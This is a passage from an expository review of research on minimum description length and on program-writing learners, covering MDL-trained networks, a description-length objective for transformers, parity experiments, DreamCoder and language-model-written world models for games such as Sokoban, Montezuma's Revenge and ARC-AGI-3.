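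MDL's advantage shrank when the algorithm could change the weights but not the architecture. In the two languages with equal numbers of letters, all the methods came within 0.2% of the lowest possible loss. In the English fragment, the methods still differed widely, with losses 0.8% above the minimum for MDL, 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2.

Gradient descent also moved networks away from correct solutions in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it. The increase in loss was mostly small, with final values between 0.1% and 5% above the minimum. They tried only one strength of each penalty, so a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less. However, the loss also rose slightly with no penalty.

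Gradient descent cannot minimize the MDL description length because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.501 changes the fraction that encodes it from 1/2 to 501/1000, so the length jumps. The genetic algorithm can handle jumps, but it ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days to search among very small networks, even though the starting population already contained the answer. An earlier study failed to learn the language with two kinds of bracket, which Abudy and colleagues attribute to limits of the search.

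### A length that gradient descent can reduce

Each code for a network's weights rewards only some regularities. A code that counts digits, for example, does not reward a pattern that repeats across layers. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) asked whether an objective for transformers could reward every regularity that a program can express.

They call a description-length objective *asymptotically optimal* if, for every data set, its lowest value is at most

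min<sub>z</sub> [ |z| − log<sub>2</sub> P(labels | inputs, z) ] + c

Here z is any program that finishes within given limits on time and memory, |z| is its length in bits, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Larger transformers allow higher limits. As the limits grow, the best transformer under such an objective compresses the labels as well as the best two-part code of any kind, to within a constant.

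Shaw and colleagues proved that such objectives exist by constructing one.

1. Choose a universal computer, and limit its running time and memory.
2. Place extra tokens before the transformer's input, and store the bits of a program in the numbers that represent these tokens.
3. Set all the other weights so that the transformer runs the stored program on the input. More layers allow more steps.
4. Give the weight setting that stores program z a code of |z| bits, and exclude every setting that does not store a program in this way.

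This objective meets the definition but is useless for training, because the permitted settings are isolated points and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Their trainable version replaces each weight with a probability distribution q over its possible values. The weight's description length in bits is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(q/p), where p is a prior shared by a group of weights. The prior is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves, and training adjusts the curves along with the weights.

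Suppose the prior has two very narrow peaks of equal size, at −1 and 1. Fixing a weight at 1 then adds one bit to the description length. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep the prior's distribution, so that q = p, and adds no bits. If a transformer has room for a 1,000-bit program but stores a 200-bit one, the program adds 200 bits and the 800 unused places add none. Shaw and colleagues proved that this version is also asymptotically optimal if all layers use the same weights and groups of weights share a prior.

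The guarantee is of limited practical use because the constant c may be larger than a real data set, and the theorem concerns only the lowest value of the objective, which training may not reach.

Researchers tested whether training finds a compact solution to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 digits. The researchers trained transformers from random weights and also compiled a program for parity directly into a transformer's weights.

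| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Sending the training labels directly would take about 100,000 bits. The compiled network describes them in less than a hundredth of that, while the network that started from random weights takes 28 times as much. The objective therefore ranks the general solution far above the one that training found, so the problem is in the search. The evidence is clear, but it covers only one task, for which the experimenters already knew the right program.

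A smaller experiment, in which a network with one hidden layer had to copy four binary digits, suggests a cause. Weights chosen by hand gave a total description length of 99 bits, while the best run from random weights reached 337. In the trained network, the bell curves of the prior had merged into one, so no particular value had a short code. Once that happens, moving weights towards a few shared values no longer saves many bits. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training procedures that prevent this collapse, or for other objectives with the same guarantee.

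### Libraries of routines

A learner could also search for a short program directly, instead of training a network to behave like one. DreamCoder, a 2021 system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, does this for many problems at once. It writes small programs that solve the problems, finds code that several of them share, and turns shared code into a library routine when this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.

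DreamCoder measures the length of many programs together, so its penalty on length directly rewards reusable parts. Elmoznino and colleagues described this effect with two programs that shared a block of ten lines. Turning the block into a function was worthwhile only when the two programs were joined. Shorter blocks need more uses. By the same count, a block of three lines has to occur three times before a function makes the code shorter.

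### World models that language models write

In recent systems, a language model writes the program. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), GPT-4 writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward after each action. The program must meet two conditions, neither of which depends on its length. It must reproduce every step the agent has recorded, and it must be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find some way to earn a reward. When the program gets a step wrong, GPT-4 receives that step and corrects the code.

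In Sokoban, WorldCoder built its model from 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes, although levels with five or more were too hard for the planner. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, needed over a million steps for levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered Sokoban, but GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels when it chose the moves itself. Tang and colleagues also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned this unfamiliar rule.

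Tang and colleagues tested whether their system could transfer what it learned to new tasks in Minigrid, where neural learners had needed millions of trials in Geffner's example. After learning how keys and doors work, the system could follow a new instruction to open a door without exploring further. It revised its old program for each new task but had no library of shared routines, and they left building one for future work.

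A single program becomes hard to find when a world has many rules. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each for one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. Each program i gives a probability p<sub>i</sub> to every possible next state, and the model combines them:

P(next state) ∝ p<sub>1</sub><sup>θ<sub>1</sub></sup> · p<sub>2</sub><sup>θ<sub>2</sub></sup> · …

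A program that does not predict a feature treats all of that feature's values as equally likely, so it leaves the other programs' predictions of the feature unchanged. Gradient-based optimisation sets the exponents θ<sub>i</sub>, with a penalty on their total size, and the system deletes programs whose exponent falls below 0.01. This can reduce the number of programs, but the penalty does not increase with program length.

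The system learned two Atari games from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames, followed by at most 3,000 steps of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb and jump to reach a key, it collected the key even though the demonstration didn't show this. It also collected the key in a version with more enemies and rearranged ladders, for which it had no demonstration. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, did not succeed in either version in 20 million steps.

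The planning was unreliable and succeeded in only five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on the altered one. In Pong, the system lost by about 12 points, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. Programs therefore had a large advantage when data were scarce, but they did not always end up more skilled.

The program for Montezuma's Revenge had over 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's program for the same game had fewer than 100 and predicted less accurately. It got 58% of the moving objects' attributes right on new frames of the original game, compared with 76% for the long program, and 65% compared with 83% in the altered game. It also let the player fly around the map. But the short program fitted the demonstration worse too, with 75% of attributes right compared with 93%, so the comparison isn't evidence against preferring the shorter of two models that fit equally well. The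 comparison does show that a long model can still generalize to new levels.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) added a library of action schemas, such as "unlock", which the system, TheoryCoder-2, tries to reuse in each new environment. A language model writes the schemas, and a planner uses them to choose a sequence of broad steps. A Python program then works out the individual moves.

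TheoryCoder-2 used about 33,000 tokens of language-model input and output to learn unlocking in a grid world with keys and doors. It then used 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each of three later levels that combined unlocking with picking things up. Without its library, it used about 45,000 per level, and WorldCoder used about 120,000. TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three levels, and no other type of system solved both. Removing the library did not reduce the number of tasks TheoryCoder-2 could solve, so reuse saved computation but did not make new solutions possible.

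TheoryCoder-2 does not penalise length. Ahmed and colleagues mention code length only as one possible measure of how good a schema is. The system was sensitive to names. When the data labelled doors as "open_door" and "closed_door", it wrongly treated opening a door as removing it from the world. Describing a door as one object that could be open or closed solved the problem.

These systems assume that the agent can see the whole state or reconstruct it from its observations. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) applies the approach to POMDPs, environments in which part of the state is hidden. It never gives the learner the hidden part, and it scores programs by how well they predict observations. Its agent was competitive with deep reinforcement learning that had 330 times as many episodes.

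### Asking for simpler code

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tests an agent that is told to keep its model short. The agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It writes a Python model of the game, checks the model against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan. A controlling program repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the model and replace special cases with shared rules. The simplified model must still reproduce all past observations.

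Rodionov describes this as a practical substitute for MDL. The method does not measure the length of the code or set how many bits an error is worth.

The agent completed all the levels of 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and of eight with the older GPT-5.4. Technical interruptions, such as service failures and usage limits, ended seven of GPT-5.5's ten unfinished games. In another, the agent took nearly 1,600 actions without completing the first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong or overly specific model of the game and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

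The results don't show that simplification helped. Preliminary runs suggested that simpler versions of the agent might do about as well, but Rodionov excluded those runs because the test setup let agents obtain outside information. A clean comparison would remove only the instructions to simplify.

### Short weights and short code

The two network methods count bits in a code that the experimenters fixed beforehand. Among the program-writing systems, only DreamCoder's library has a comparable rule. The newer systems still favour programs with short descriptions in one sense, because a language model gives each program a probability p, and −log<sub>2</sub> p is a description length. A program with thousands of lines can be short by this measure if the lines follow a familiar pattern that makes them probable under the model. This resembles Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal to measure length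 relative to what the learner can already reach. The experiments above do not measure these lengths, so they can't show whether programs with higher probability generalise better.

The language model also makes the search much easier. Gradient descent from random weights did not find a general method for parity, although the task is trivial for a programmer. GPT-4 starts with knowledge of programming and of many games, and each failed prediction shows which step its code gets wrong. Most of the experience behind the Sokoban result therefore came from the language model's own training rather than from the 50 actions in the game. Using a language model to write the code fits Geffner's proposal that a neural network may do the search while the model is expressed in a formal language. However, Python excludes far fewer models than STRIPS, so the restriction comes mainly from what the language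 model is likely to write.

The evidence for transfer to new kinds of cases is stronger for programs than for networks trained to have short descriptions. In the parity experiment, only the compiled network worked reliably on longer strings, and a programmer had built in that generality. The Atari programs worked on levels with more objects because they contain loops such as "for each player, check each ladder". Such a loop refers to objects by type, as an action schema does, so an extra ladder needs no new code.

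Such loops need data in which the objects have already been identified. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the object detector separately for each Atari game, which made testing the full set impractical. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls models written as code verifiable and reusable, but notes that each one is specific to a particular environment. TheoryCoder-2's schemas are a partial exception because they carried over between games, but only between games that supplied their objects as text.
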